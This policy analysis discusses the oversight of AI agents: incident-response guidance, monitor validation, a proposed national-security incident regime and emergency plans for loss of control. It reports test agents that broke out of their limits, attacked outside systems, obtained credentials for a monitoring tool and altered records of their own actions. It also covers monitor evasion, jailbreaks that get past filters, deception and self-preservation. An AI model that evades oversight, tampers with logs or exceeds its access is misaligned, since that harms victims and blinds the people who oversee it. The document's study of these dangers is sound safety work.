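The agencies want organisations to consult the practices continuously, so the numbers are not a strict sequence. This matters most for practices 5 and 6, because an operator should not let an agent keep attacking someone while the operator finishes collecting evidence. Pausing the agent without deleting its memory or records can often stop the attack and preserve the evidence.

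Practice 1 mostly applies familiar security principles to agents. For example, an agent should have only the access it needs, and the operator should limit and monitor its connections to other agents and to the internet. These measures correspond to the framework's outcomes on access permissions (PR.AA-05) and protecting networks from unauthorised use (PR.IR-01). The operator should also be able to stop an agent quickly, which corresponds to the outcome on containing incidents (RS.MI-01).

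The assumption behind these controls is new. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, whereas in ordinary risk assessment an organisation estimates how likely it is that someone will find and use a weakness. A small mistake in a test environment therefore deserves a much higher likelihood rating than the same mistake on an office network that few attackers have noticed.

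The agencies also recommend giving agents clear instructions about the task's scope and any rules of engagement. This is the only recommendation under practice 1 without a reference to the framework or another guide, perhaps because conventional software doesn't need instructions about which targets are off limits. Clear instructions wouldn't stop an agent that ignores them, but they would help with the Meta case. If the staff had listed the permitted targets, the model might have left the real company alone, and if it had attacked anyway, the attack would clearly have been uninstructed.

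### Severity scores and drills

Under practice 2, each organisation should set indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. The agencies cite the framework's outcomes on choosing responses to risk (ID.RA-06) and on categorising and prioritising incidents (RS.MA-03). But they provide no common severity scale, and list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work.

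This omission affects the rest of the guidance, because the agencies say that severity may determine whether some practices apply. Until there is a common scale, a developer largely decides for itself how much of the guidance an incident calls for. Suppose two companies each use a scale from 1 to 4 and notify the government of anything that scores 3 or more. One scores harm to outsiders, and the other scores loss of control over the agent:

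| Event | Company that scores outside harm | Company that scores loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| An agent secretly gains administrator access to internal systems | 1 | 4 |
| An agent misreads its task and emails private data to 500 customers | 3 | 1 |

Each company would report an event that the other would not, and officials comparing their reports would learn little about which company had the bigger problem. The agencies do name two factors that affect severity: the actions an agent took and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. A developer could score each factor separately and act on the higher score. Both companies in this example would then report both events.

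The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. They cite the framework's outcome on learning from security tests and exercises (ID.IM-02). A useful drill for a control incident would begin with an alert that staff soon trace to their own test, whereas a conventional exercise might begin with an intruder. OpenAI's staff made their mistake in June just after tracing an alert to their own test. The organisers could measure how long it takes someone to stop the test.

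They should also rehearse reporting, which is easy to leave out. Staff might have to find a responsible person at an unfamiliar foreign agency in the middle of the night and explain that an AI agent has entered its systems. OpenAI's email to Services Australia suggests this is harder than it seems.

Developers should also create channels for outsiders to report control incidents. These would help a victim that knows whose agents attacked it, but Hugging Face did not know. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe. Checking whether its own agents were responsible would have been more useful. Developers could run this check whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified agents.

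### AI that monitors AI

The Detect stage has prompted the most technical disagreement. Johnson reports that METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests. He attributed this to the volume of data. Johnson also reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, though this is more a guess than an estimate.

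Painter's explanation is convincing. Even at one minute each, reviewing a billion test runs would take more than 8,000 people a full year. Human reviewers can't replace AI monitors at that scale, so the practical questions are how to check the monitors and what to use alongside them.

Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI monitors, but the passage quoted in support is about testing a developer's controls. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both humans and AI systems try to defeat those controls before deployment, with AI systems doing so only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. This is good advice, but it doesn't establish how much human monitoring is enough.

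Practice 4, on validating and securing monitors, is more relevant. Suppose a monitor checks a million runs, 50 of which contain a serious violation. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. Staff would receive about 1,045 alerts, a manageable number. Of these, 45 would be real, and the monitor would miss the other five violations.

If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs, they would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding even one of those five. Planting 200 staged violations and counting how many the monitor catches would be more informative. If it catches 180, staff have some evidence that it catches about 90% of violations. The real figure could be lower, because an agent trying to hide its actions may be harder to catch than a staged example.

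Securing the monitor is just as important, because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool and altered records of their own actions. The monitor should read a protected copy of the records, and the agent should not be able to access the monitor's controls.

Experts told Johnson that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best. The events of 2026 support this, but OpenAI's staff overrode the monitor's warning in June, so human oversight isn't necessarily the reliable part. Human reviewers need clear criteria for stopping a test, and technical limits should hold even when both the monitor and the reviewer are wrong.

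### Outside auditors

The agencies also encourage developers to have independent external auditors and evaluators assess their controls and monitoring. Critics already think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a small group of little-known non-profits and research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research. According to Johnson, they ask why the companies don't use more established cybersecurity or incident response firms.

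The critics have a point about containment, since a firm that handles intrusions every week is more likely to notice an exposed password or a badly designed approval process. But METR and Redwood Research have expertise that such firms may lack. An ordinary security review could have closed every hole in OpenAI's network without establishing why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and the reason affects how OpenAI should train its models.

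A serious incident probably calls for both kinds of expertise. The auditor's remit may matter more than its reputation. A famous security firm with the narrow remit that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood would also have missed the June decision to continue the test. Auditors should be able to investigate an incident from the first warning to the last notice and publish their findings, with redactions for security.

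### Evidence and the decision to resume

The victim of an ordinary intrusion has to reconstruct what the attacker did from traces on its own systems. In a control incident, the operator may have the attacking agent's instructions, model version, messages and record of actions, so Practice 5 is important for the victim's recovery as well as the operator's investigation. An early copy of OpenAI's records might have helped Hugging Face's responders tell the agents' test code from real malware, although they would have needed to allow for gaps and alterations in the records.

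NIST still lists monitoring and evidence collection as areas for further work, along with clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. The division of responsibility is particularly important for rented agents, because the deployer may hold the record of what the agent did on its network while the developer holds the model and the record of its reasoning. If either deletes its records after a week, the other may never be able to explain an incident.

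Johnson reports that the agencies want developers to adopt policies on when to take a model or test offline. They also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to make those decisions only once they know the relevant risks. Waiting for that information is sensible before a restart but could be dangerous before a pause, since agents can do a lot of damage while staff prepare a briefing. A company could let on-call staff pause any test immediately and leave the decision to restart it to executives. This would also fit the agencies' recommendation that organisations have ways to stop agents rapidly.

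Practice 7 differs from ordinary recovery, which usually aims to restore a service as quickly as safety allows. A hospital needs its records back, but a developer can usually leave a test switched off, even if the delay is expensive. Restoring the previous setup isn't enough, because the agents have already got through it. OpenAI's quick restart in July showed that closing only the route the agents used isn't enough either.

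Verification also takes more trials than one might expect. Suppose a developer strengthens its controls and then completes 300 trial runs without a violation. If one run in 100 would still lead to a violation, there would be about a 5% chance of getting this result. At that rate, a test with 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the Hugging Face investigation, would produce about 12 violations. The developer might reasonably accept this risk if the agents could reach only dummy systems, but not if a violation could affect a hospital.

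Even very strong containment does not correct a model that has learned to look for ways around its limits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a broader requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries.

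OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would still be better than a meeting where executives hear that the team has fixed the problem, because it would give them a written argument to examine, which an outside auditor could later check against the evidence. Someone other than the team running the test should write or at least review that argument, since the team will usually want to get back to work.

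### Notice to victims, government and the public

The agencies made reporting a separate stage with three practices, while the Cybersecurity Framework has no Report function and puts communication under Respond and Recover. This emphasis is justified because the developer of an AI agent may be the only party that knows about a control incident, whereas the victim of an ordinary intrusion normally discovers it before anyone on the attacker's side admits to it.

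Practice 8 should discourage delays like OpenAI's in telling Services Australia about the Medicare breach. A useful early notice would include the affected system, the time of the intrusion, whether the agent could still have access, and a contact for questions. The developer could send this before it knows why the agent acted, since the victim needs to secure its systems either way.

A government official who receives reports from several developers may notice that the same contractor or software flaw is involved in each incident. If an agent enters a military network, the government may also need to establish quickly that the intruder wasn't a foreign state. Reporting to the government should not delay notice to the victim, and the developer should tell each that it has notified the other so that they don't unknowingly run separate investigations.

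Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The objection is largely fair. The agencies wrote for the organisations that run the agents, so victims' protection depends mostly on whether those organisations choose to follow the practices. Victims can use NIST's general response guide to contain an intrusion, but it won't help them obtain an AI company's records. A companion guide for victims could explain how to recognise an agent's activity, whom to contact and what evidence to request.

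Public disclosure will probably remain the most contested of the three reporting practices. A developer may want to protect its reputation, but it may also have good reason to withhold details of a flaw that others could exploit. It can usually publish the date, the type of target and the control that failed without explaining how to repeat the attack. An intelligence agency that can't publish even this much could share a classified account with other agencies that use similar agents.

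### Voluntary practices

The practices are voluntary. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that two days before the agencies published them, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the Trump administration to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing. The federal rule that would require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

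The agencies justify flexible guidance by saying that the field is changing quickly, and they expect new technical solutions to keep reshaping how organisations carry out the practices. Britain's AI Security Institute takes a similar view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published four days before the American guidance. It says that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. The institute does not seek to mandate requirements, but hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

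A strong argument against writing detailed technical controls into law is that agents could learn to evade a required monitor, and companies might keep it anyway because the law demanded it. Voluntary guidance can also appear much sooner than a regulation. The agencies published theirs less than three months after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach.

The argument is much weaker for the organisational practices. However AI advances, developers will still need to name someone who can stop a test, preserve evidence, and tell victims about break-ins. The government could make those duties compulsory while leaving the choice of controls and monitors to developers. It would still need a common severity scale, or at least a clear description of the events that trigger each duty, because companies can't reliably comply with a requirement to report "significant" actions without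 a definition of "significant".

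## A mandatory incident regime for national security threats

A legal duty to report AI incidents needs a trigger that staff can recognise before they understand what has gone wrong. Ortega (2025) suggested one in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published the proposal in March 2025, about a year and a half before the federal practices appeared.

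Before releasing a frontier AI system, a provider would have to explain in writing why the system does not threaten national security. Any later event that undermined the explanation would be an incident. The provider would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which could investigate and then order all relevant providers to strengthen their security.

### The comparison with other dangerous sectors

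Ortega calls a sector "security-critical" if it poses extreme risks to national security, and argues that the worst events in such sectors could kill thousands of people within months. Civil nuclear power, aviation and dual-use life science research (such as work on pathogens that someone could misuse) all qualify. A 1975 report for the US nuclear regulator estimated that the worst reactor accident would cause 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people. One paper estimates that a pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill tens of millions.

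On this argument, frontier AI belongs in the same group because it could help someone make a bioweapon or bring down an electricity grid, or could escape human control. Ortega accepted that the systems available in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger, but argued for acting early because OpenAI's ratings of its own systems' biological and cyber risks had risen from low to medium within months.

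The death tolls are a good reason to have some incident regime for AI, but they don't show that an existing regime from another field would work for it. Lab staff usually know when they have spilled a pathogen, whereas an AI provider may see only a conversation that looks like ordinary programming. Aviation's death toll reaches the thousands only because Ortega counts a deliberate attack; the deadliest accident in the paper, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, cites earlier work which found that nuclear power, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer partial lessons for AI but not a complete template. Each part of the proposal therefore needs its own justification.

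### The national security case

A national security case is a safety case about threats to a country. It makes a broad claim, such as that the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support it, such as that the system cannot help a particular kind of attacker carry out a particular kind of attack. Test results support those claims. For example, a "human uplift" study might show that novices who use the AI are no better at finding security flaws than novices who work alone.

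An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. Suppose a provider has claimed that its system cannot meaningfully help someone without cyber expertise to intercept and alter the messages between machines in critical infrastructure. If the provider then discovers that the system is coaching a user through such an attack on an electrical substation, it must report the incident even if the power supply has not been disrupted.

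Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. If a provider learns at night that someone will use its system to help flood a water treatment plant's computers with traffic, there may be nobody on call who knows whether that could endanger the water supply. With a case, experts would have done much of this thinking beforehand. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of the proposal, describes the aim as a "narrow corridor" between missed threats and unnecessary alarms.

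The definition also covers near-misses, including the kind of thwarted bioweapon attempt that NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident leaves out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that AI still has no widely adopted system for tracking near-misses, although mature high-risk industries have such systems.

### What comes from which regime

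The agency's role begins with the 24-hour notice, which the provider could give through an emergency phone line or a mailbox that officials watch at all hours. The notice would briefly describe the events, their effects and the steps the provider has taken. If the danger is ongoing, the agency coordinates containment with other agencies and companies.

Once the danger has passed, the agency could use two legal powers. An "intelligence-gathering authority" would let it demand documents, logs and access to the AI system, including some access to the model's internal workings. A "security-strengthening authority" would let it require changes from all relevant providers, including those that had no incident. Ortega takes most of these elements from American regulators:

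| Element | Civil aviation | Dual-use life sciences | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of events that hurt nobody | Fire in flight; a crew member too ill to work | An organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill | A safety system fails, even if nobody needed it |
| Fast notice | Immediately | Within 24 hours | Within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
| Emergency containment | Closure of US airspace on 11 September 2001 | No direct example; Singapore's quarantines against SARS in 2003 come closest | Partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 |
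| Investigation | Access to the crash site, flight logs and staff | Inspection of laboratories without warning | Interviews with staff and access to operating logs |
| New rules after an incident | Reinforced cockpit doors | No example cited | At least two government inspectors based at every plant |

Under the nuclear rules, the duty to report near-misses can cover a failed safeguard even when no accident seems imminent. In 2024 the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment structure, which helps hold in radiation if a reactor core melts, had not worked for eight hours. Nothing suggested that a meltdown was about to happen. An AI provider might similarly have to report that its filter for dangerous requests had been off for eight hours, even if no one had exploited the lapse.

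The proposal's central idea, which Ortega presents as new, is to let each provider's own case determine what it must report. In all three sectors in the table, officials write the list of reportable events. These precedents support clear criteria and near-miss reporting, but they don't show that a company can be trusted to draft the criteria itself.

### From a claim to new rules

Ortega illustrates the whole process with an invented phishing attack on the electricity grid:

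1. **Claim.** The provider's case concedes that its system could help with a cyberattack. It claims that the safeguards are robust against jailbreaks, so the system poses no cyber threat.
2. **Event.** The provider discovers that someone has used the system to develop a sophisticated phishing attack on the grid's employees. The safeguards have failed, which weakens the claim.
3. **Notice.** Six hours later, the provider calls the agency. It describes the attack, the network addresses it has blocked and what it knows about the attacker.
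4. **Containment.** The agency warns the grid's operators, checks that the attack has not yet taken place and gives the attacker's details to law enforcement.
5. **Investigation.** Twenty days after the notice, the agency obtains the full record of the attacker's requests and the system's answers. It finds a new jailbreak that got past Llama Guard, a small model that screens both. By changing parts of the requests and trying again, it works out which parts mattered.
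6. **Follow-up.** The agency finds more requests that would have got through and turns them into a test. Providers must run the test before they release a system, and any provider whose case ignores phishing must add it.

The provider in this example had to report the event only because its claim about jailbreaks was broad enough to cover phishing, which it had not considered. The phishing attack would not have contradicted a narrower claim, such as that the system cannot write working malware.

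Ortega concludes that the new test prevents similar attacks, which is optimistic because providers could train their filters to block the requests in the test and still miss slightly different ones. The agency should keep some of its examples secret and change them regularly.

The example is also easy to judge because a single successful jailbreak refutes an absolute claim. A careful provider would more likely claim that at most one in 1,000 malicious requests gets through. If it then checked 2,000 malicious requests, a true rate of one in 1,000 would produce about two successes on average, and six or more only about 2% of the time. The provider and the agency could therefore agree beforehand that the provider must report six or more successes, or any single success that endangers something as important as the grid. Ortega doesn't specify how strong the evidence against a claim must be, but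 a workable law would have to.

### The incentive to claim little

A provider that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this problem in a footnote and suggests that the agency could review each case before release. The agency could at least insist on high-level claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If someone then used the system to spread malware, that would count against the claim even if the case never mentioned malware.

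This reply solves one problem but makes the definition hard to apply again. Someone on call at night still has to decide whether an event suggests that the cyber risk is "unacceptable", which is about as hard as deciding whether it "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. The definition is easy to apply only when the claims are specific, and specific claims are also the easiest for a provider to word to its advantage.

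Developers' existing documents give some idea of what they would write if left to decide for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. These frameworks set out how a company will manage catastrophic risks across its models. A national security case would cover only one system, but it would need much of the same content, especially measurable limits on the system's capabilities and on how often its safeguards may fail.

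Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying competitors.

The results on measurable claims were worse:

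- No company scored above 10% on numerical limits for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.
- Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They typically used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help was meaningful.
- None showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within the level it considered acceptable.

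One exception was OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which an outsider with the right data could check. It required progress equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Meta's framework, by contrast, applied its threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. In a national security case, the claim could then still hold after an attack that used Meta's model, as long as a competitor's model could have helped just as much.

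Some commitments also became weaker. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August its framework said only that the company "may" do so. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly double the 2020–2024 rate of AI research with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates". If definitions of incidents depended on documents like these, companies could reduce their reporting duties by editing the documents.

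Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and another team might have scored ambiguous passages differently. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision, in which the company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Even if the scores were far off, the frameworks would still lack the numerical safeguard limits that a case needs.

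A better arrangement would borrow more from the nuclear regime. The agency could write a short list of events that every provider must report, such as the theft of a model or the failure of an important safeguard, and use the national security case to cover events not on the list. Providers would then have some clear duties even if their cases were vague. The shared list would also keep a provider from looking more dangerous merely because it had promised more in its case.

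### Investigating causes that are hard to find

Air accident investigators can often trace a crash to a part, a procedure or a decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) shows why this is harder with AI. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the training records, but it could say only that a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part". A government agency with less data and less experience of the model would probably not do better.

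BCS, the British professional body for computing, answers that "very difficult" does not mean impossible, and that people who claim otherwise may have something to hide. It points out that air accident investigators already deal with human brains, which are neural networks too. AI investigators have one advantage, because they can run a copy of the model thousands of times with small changes to its instructions, which air accident investigators cannot do with a pilot.

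Ortega accepts that nobody can yet reliably explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, and wants access to them mainly to speed up experiments from the outside. This approach is enough for the phishing case, where the agency only has to find out which words defeated the filter. It may not be enough when an agent attacks someone on its own initiative. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and the outside investigators studied the same agents and still disagreed about why the agents had done it. The aviation analogy therefore works better for misuse than for loss of control.

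Either kind of investigation depends on records, and in Ortega's example the agency starts investigating only 20 days after the notice. The law would therefore have to set how long providers must keep activity logs, system documentation and details of tools, all of which Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to request.

Aviation also differs from the proposal in separating investigation from rulemaking. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. Ortega would give both powers to one agency, as Congress did with nuclear power. If that agency also reviewed national security cases before release, it would sometimes have to investigate whether its own review had been careless. *Beyond Training* warns against letting the same actors play several roles, and CSET, a research centre at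 Georgetown University, has recommended a separate investigation board for AI. The idea has also spread to state policy. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a 2026 guide by the Aspen Policy Academy that proposes a standard process for Utah.

Separate bodies might also get franker reports, because people are less willing to volunteer a mistake to an office that can fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub for AI, partly modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system.

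A voluntary hub would be useful for minor faults, but companies have the strongest reasons to stay silent about the incidents that matter most to national security. European aviation law offers a compromise by requiring reports without punishing the person who makes them and by removing identifying details, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of incident reporting for AI agents. An AI law could likewise punish a provider for hiding an incident but not for reporting it honestly. Removing names would work less well for AI, since only a few companies make frontier models and officials could probably guess which one had filed a report.

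### What an agency could do in a day

Ortega chose 24 hours to balance the agency's need for speed against the time a provider needs to consult experts and check its case. The deadline is realistic because the first notice requires no diagnosis. Sidhu and colleagues consider how much an early report should include about causes an open question. Under the European Commission's draft template, which takes a similar approach to Ortega's, providers give the likely cause at first and the definite cause in a final report.

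The agency's ability to act on the notice is less certain. On 11 September 2001, aviation officials closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, but they already had authority over the airspace and a way to reach the pilots. Ortega tasks the AI agency with coordinating containment but does not specify a power to make the provider suspend its system. The "security-strengthening authority" applies only after the danger has passed. If a provider refused to switch off a profitable model, the agency might spend the first day looking for legal authority to compel it.

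The paper also does not address whether the agency would have the technical skill to investigate. It would need some of that skill as soon as an incident was reported, because an official who cannot tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one will either alert everyone or no one. Still, a phone line answered by an expert would be a large improvement on the mailbox where OpenAI's message about the Medicare breach waited for 36 hours.

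A one-day reporting deadline leaves enough time to warn a grid operator about phishing emails, and a report within a day could be very valuable if someone still needs months of laboratory work to make a bioweapon. But a day is too long for an automated intrusion that takes three hours. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and California and the European Union already vary theirs by severity. The nuclear rules are a better model for the worst cases, since some require notice within an hour.

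As with other reporting deadlines, the deadline runs only from discovery, and Ortega does not say how hard a provider must look for incidents. Automated monitoring would miss many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Ortega suggests that customers and companies building on a model may need their own way to report. Aviation relies on many such channels. Wei and Heim note that at least ten systems besides the main one contributed to US records of aircraft hitting wildlife, and the records still captured only an estimated 91% of collisions.

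### Systems that nobody has released

The proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would not have required a national security case for the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face breach or for the internal agent that entered the Medicare portal.

Ortega says that providers could in principle also write cases for internal use, but does not develop the idea. The extension would be fairly simple. Before giving agents tools in a training run or test, a developer would have to claim, with evidence, that the agents cannot reach the internet or take over the computers they run on.

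Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to notify the government in May, when one of its teams saw the first forbidden internet access. The notice would have alerted someone outside the company who had no stake in finishing the test, though it would not have stopped the agents by itself.

Extending the regime would also give the agency information about developers' most secret work. Reports would describe unreleased models and weaknesses in the computers that hold them, which would make the reports valuable to foreign intelligence services. The agency would have to protect the reports at least as well as the developers protect their models.

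## Emergency plans for loss of control

A developer can usually stop its own agents by ending a test or revoking their credentials. Several research groups want governments to plan for what they call loss of control, in which an AI keeps operating because it runs in too many places, controls services that people can't do without, or resists being switched off. This is far more serious than most control incidents, which can begin and end inside one company.

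In July 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

The word "potentially" leaves a lot of room for argument. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's oversight failed and nobody at the company intended the result. Whether the result was potentially catastrophic depends on what the agents could have done next, which nobody knew in the first few hours.

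### Warning signs and escalation

Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Candidates include deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers without human help. Developers do most of the checking, by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, and outsiders verify little of it. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. If anyone can download and modify a model, there may be nobody monitoring it.

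The RAND team wants governments, developers and others to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and wants researchers to build more reliable standard tests. It also recommends tracking computing resources. Large models need powerful computers, so officials who know where those computers are have a better chance of finding a runaway system and cutting it off.

Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose risks. Employee disclosure matters because managers can misjudge a warning. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the security test need not stop, a colleague who disagreed could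 have used a protected channel to alert someone outside the company.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, offers a scale that could supply the missing threshold. At level 3, several incidents in deployed systems show a consistent pattern. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways to contain the harm remain.

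The Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this scale. The agents did measurable harm and altered records of their own actions, which suggests level 4, but they came from a test of unreleased models, not from widespread incidents in deployed systems. The breach reached level 4 if any one of the signs is enough, but not if all of them are required. A government that adopted the scale would have to decide beforehand which reading applies, or officials could spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about it.

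### Misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, has a different way of deciding what to look for. According to Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, CLTR's Whittlestone and Hobbs built a threat model around three conditions for loss of control. In their usual senses, the terms mean:

- **Misalignment:** the AI pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.
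- **Corrigibility:** the AI lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. The dangerous condition is the lack of this, or incorrigibility.
- **Empowerment:** the AI has the means to act, such as skills, credentials, money or control of machinery.

The model is useful because removing any one condition should make loss of control much less likely. People can fix a misaligned system if it accepts correction, and a system without tools or connections can't do much even if it resists.

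People can also change some of these conditions much faster than others. Retraining a misaligned model may take weeks, but revoking its credentials can take minutes. Responders should therefore start by reducing the model's empowerment, as Hugging Face did when it cut off the agents' network access.

Corrigibility is the hardest of the three to assess. OpenAI managed to stop its test on 19 July, but that doesn't show what the agents would have done with more warning or more access.

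The three conditions also fit poorly when no AI system is misaligned in the ordinary sense. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and capability that a malfunction alone could set off a loss of control. An emergency plan that covered only misaligned systems would not cover such a malfunction.

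### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

A paper by Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, focuses on what to do after control is lost. It uses the narrower definition of loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where nobody controls the AI any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The paper divides the extremely costly cases into two types.

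In adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control. The response consists of increasingly severe steps. Officials authorise each step deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that relaxing it is safe.

Accidental loss of control comes from interactions between AI systems or from people's dependence on them. For example, many agents competing for electricity or money could drain a grid or a market faster than anyone can intervene. The response is a circuit-breaker, an automatic cut-off installed in advance that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall rapidly, and nuclear reactors have automatic shutdown systems.

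| Severity | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Monitor closely and isolate particular systems | Automatic off switches and human checkpoints |
| Class 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Restrict networks and computing | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

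The classes don't quite match the definition, because Class 0 includes events that a developer can easily stop alone, and regaining control of those is not "extremely costly". The Hugging Face breach, for example, would probably belong in Class 0 even though it doesn't meet the definition. This mismatch is helpful in practice because a developer's staff can use Class 0 long before anyone knows how bad an event will become.

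A more serious problem is that responders have to know which type of event they face. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that recognising the difference during detection is very important, but leaves detection and verification out of the framework. OpenAI's agents worked around their limits, which looks adversarial, but they also coordinated through thousands of unplanned messages, which looks like a system effect. After the outage of 5 July, OpenAI restarted quickly, roughly as people do with a tripped circuit-breaker, and this failed. Until responders know the type, it is safer to assume an adversary when deciding whether to restart.

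Gruetzemacher also wants circuit-breakers to fail safe, so that a broken one disconnects the AI. This design suits a test environment better than a power grid, which operators may not be able to balance by hand for long.

Containment stops the damage from growing, but it may leave the AI intact. The next step, threat neutralisation, removes the danger before anyone lifts the restrictions. For an accidental event, this could mean disabling the mechanism through which agents coordinated. An adversarial system might have left copies elsewhere or might try to persuade people to release it. OpenAI had a mild version of the problem of leftover copies when its staff overlooked a running version of the research model.

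Recovery has to repair damage caused by both the AI and the response to it. Cutting off networks for days could stop food and medicine deliveries, and a long power cut would endanger people on life support. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it preserves normal government and keeps future choices open, since emergency powers could otherwise outlast the emergency.

Because the response can do so much harm, officials need some way of deciding when to use it. Gruetzemacher suggests taking a more severe class of measures once the damage to society exceeds a threshold of about the damage the measures would do. Read literally, this could mean waiting for a catastrophe before acting to prevent one. It would be better to compare the cost of acting with the damage that action is likely to avert:

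Act if (chance of the damage) × (size of the damage) × (chance that the response works) > cost of the response

Suppose a network shutdown would cost $50 billion and would certainly stop an AI that might otherwise do $1 trillion of damage. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 5%. If it would work only half the time, the chance has to be above 10%. Nobody could estimate these numbers precisely in a crisis, but the calculation shows why a response that might fail needs stronger evidence of the threat. This applies particularly to a complete global network shutdown, which earlier RAND work described as very difficult to achieve.

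### Resilience before an emergency

Gruetzemacher's main addition to RAND's three stages of detection, escalation and containment is resilience, which partly means keeping control recoverable however capable an AI becomes. For instance, large power stations could keep a physical off switch that no one can bypass through a computer, and robots could need regular authorisation from equipment that people control. Such measures would rely on physical and mathematical limits, so that defenders don't have to outsmart the AI.

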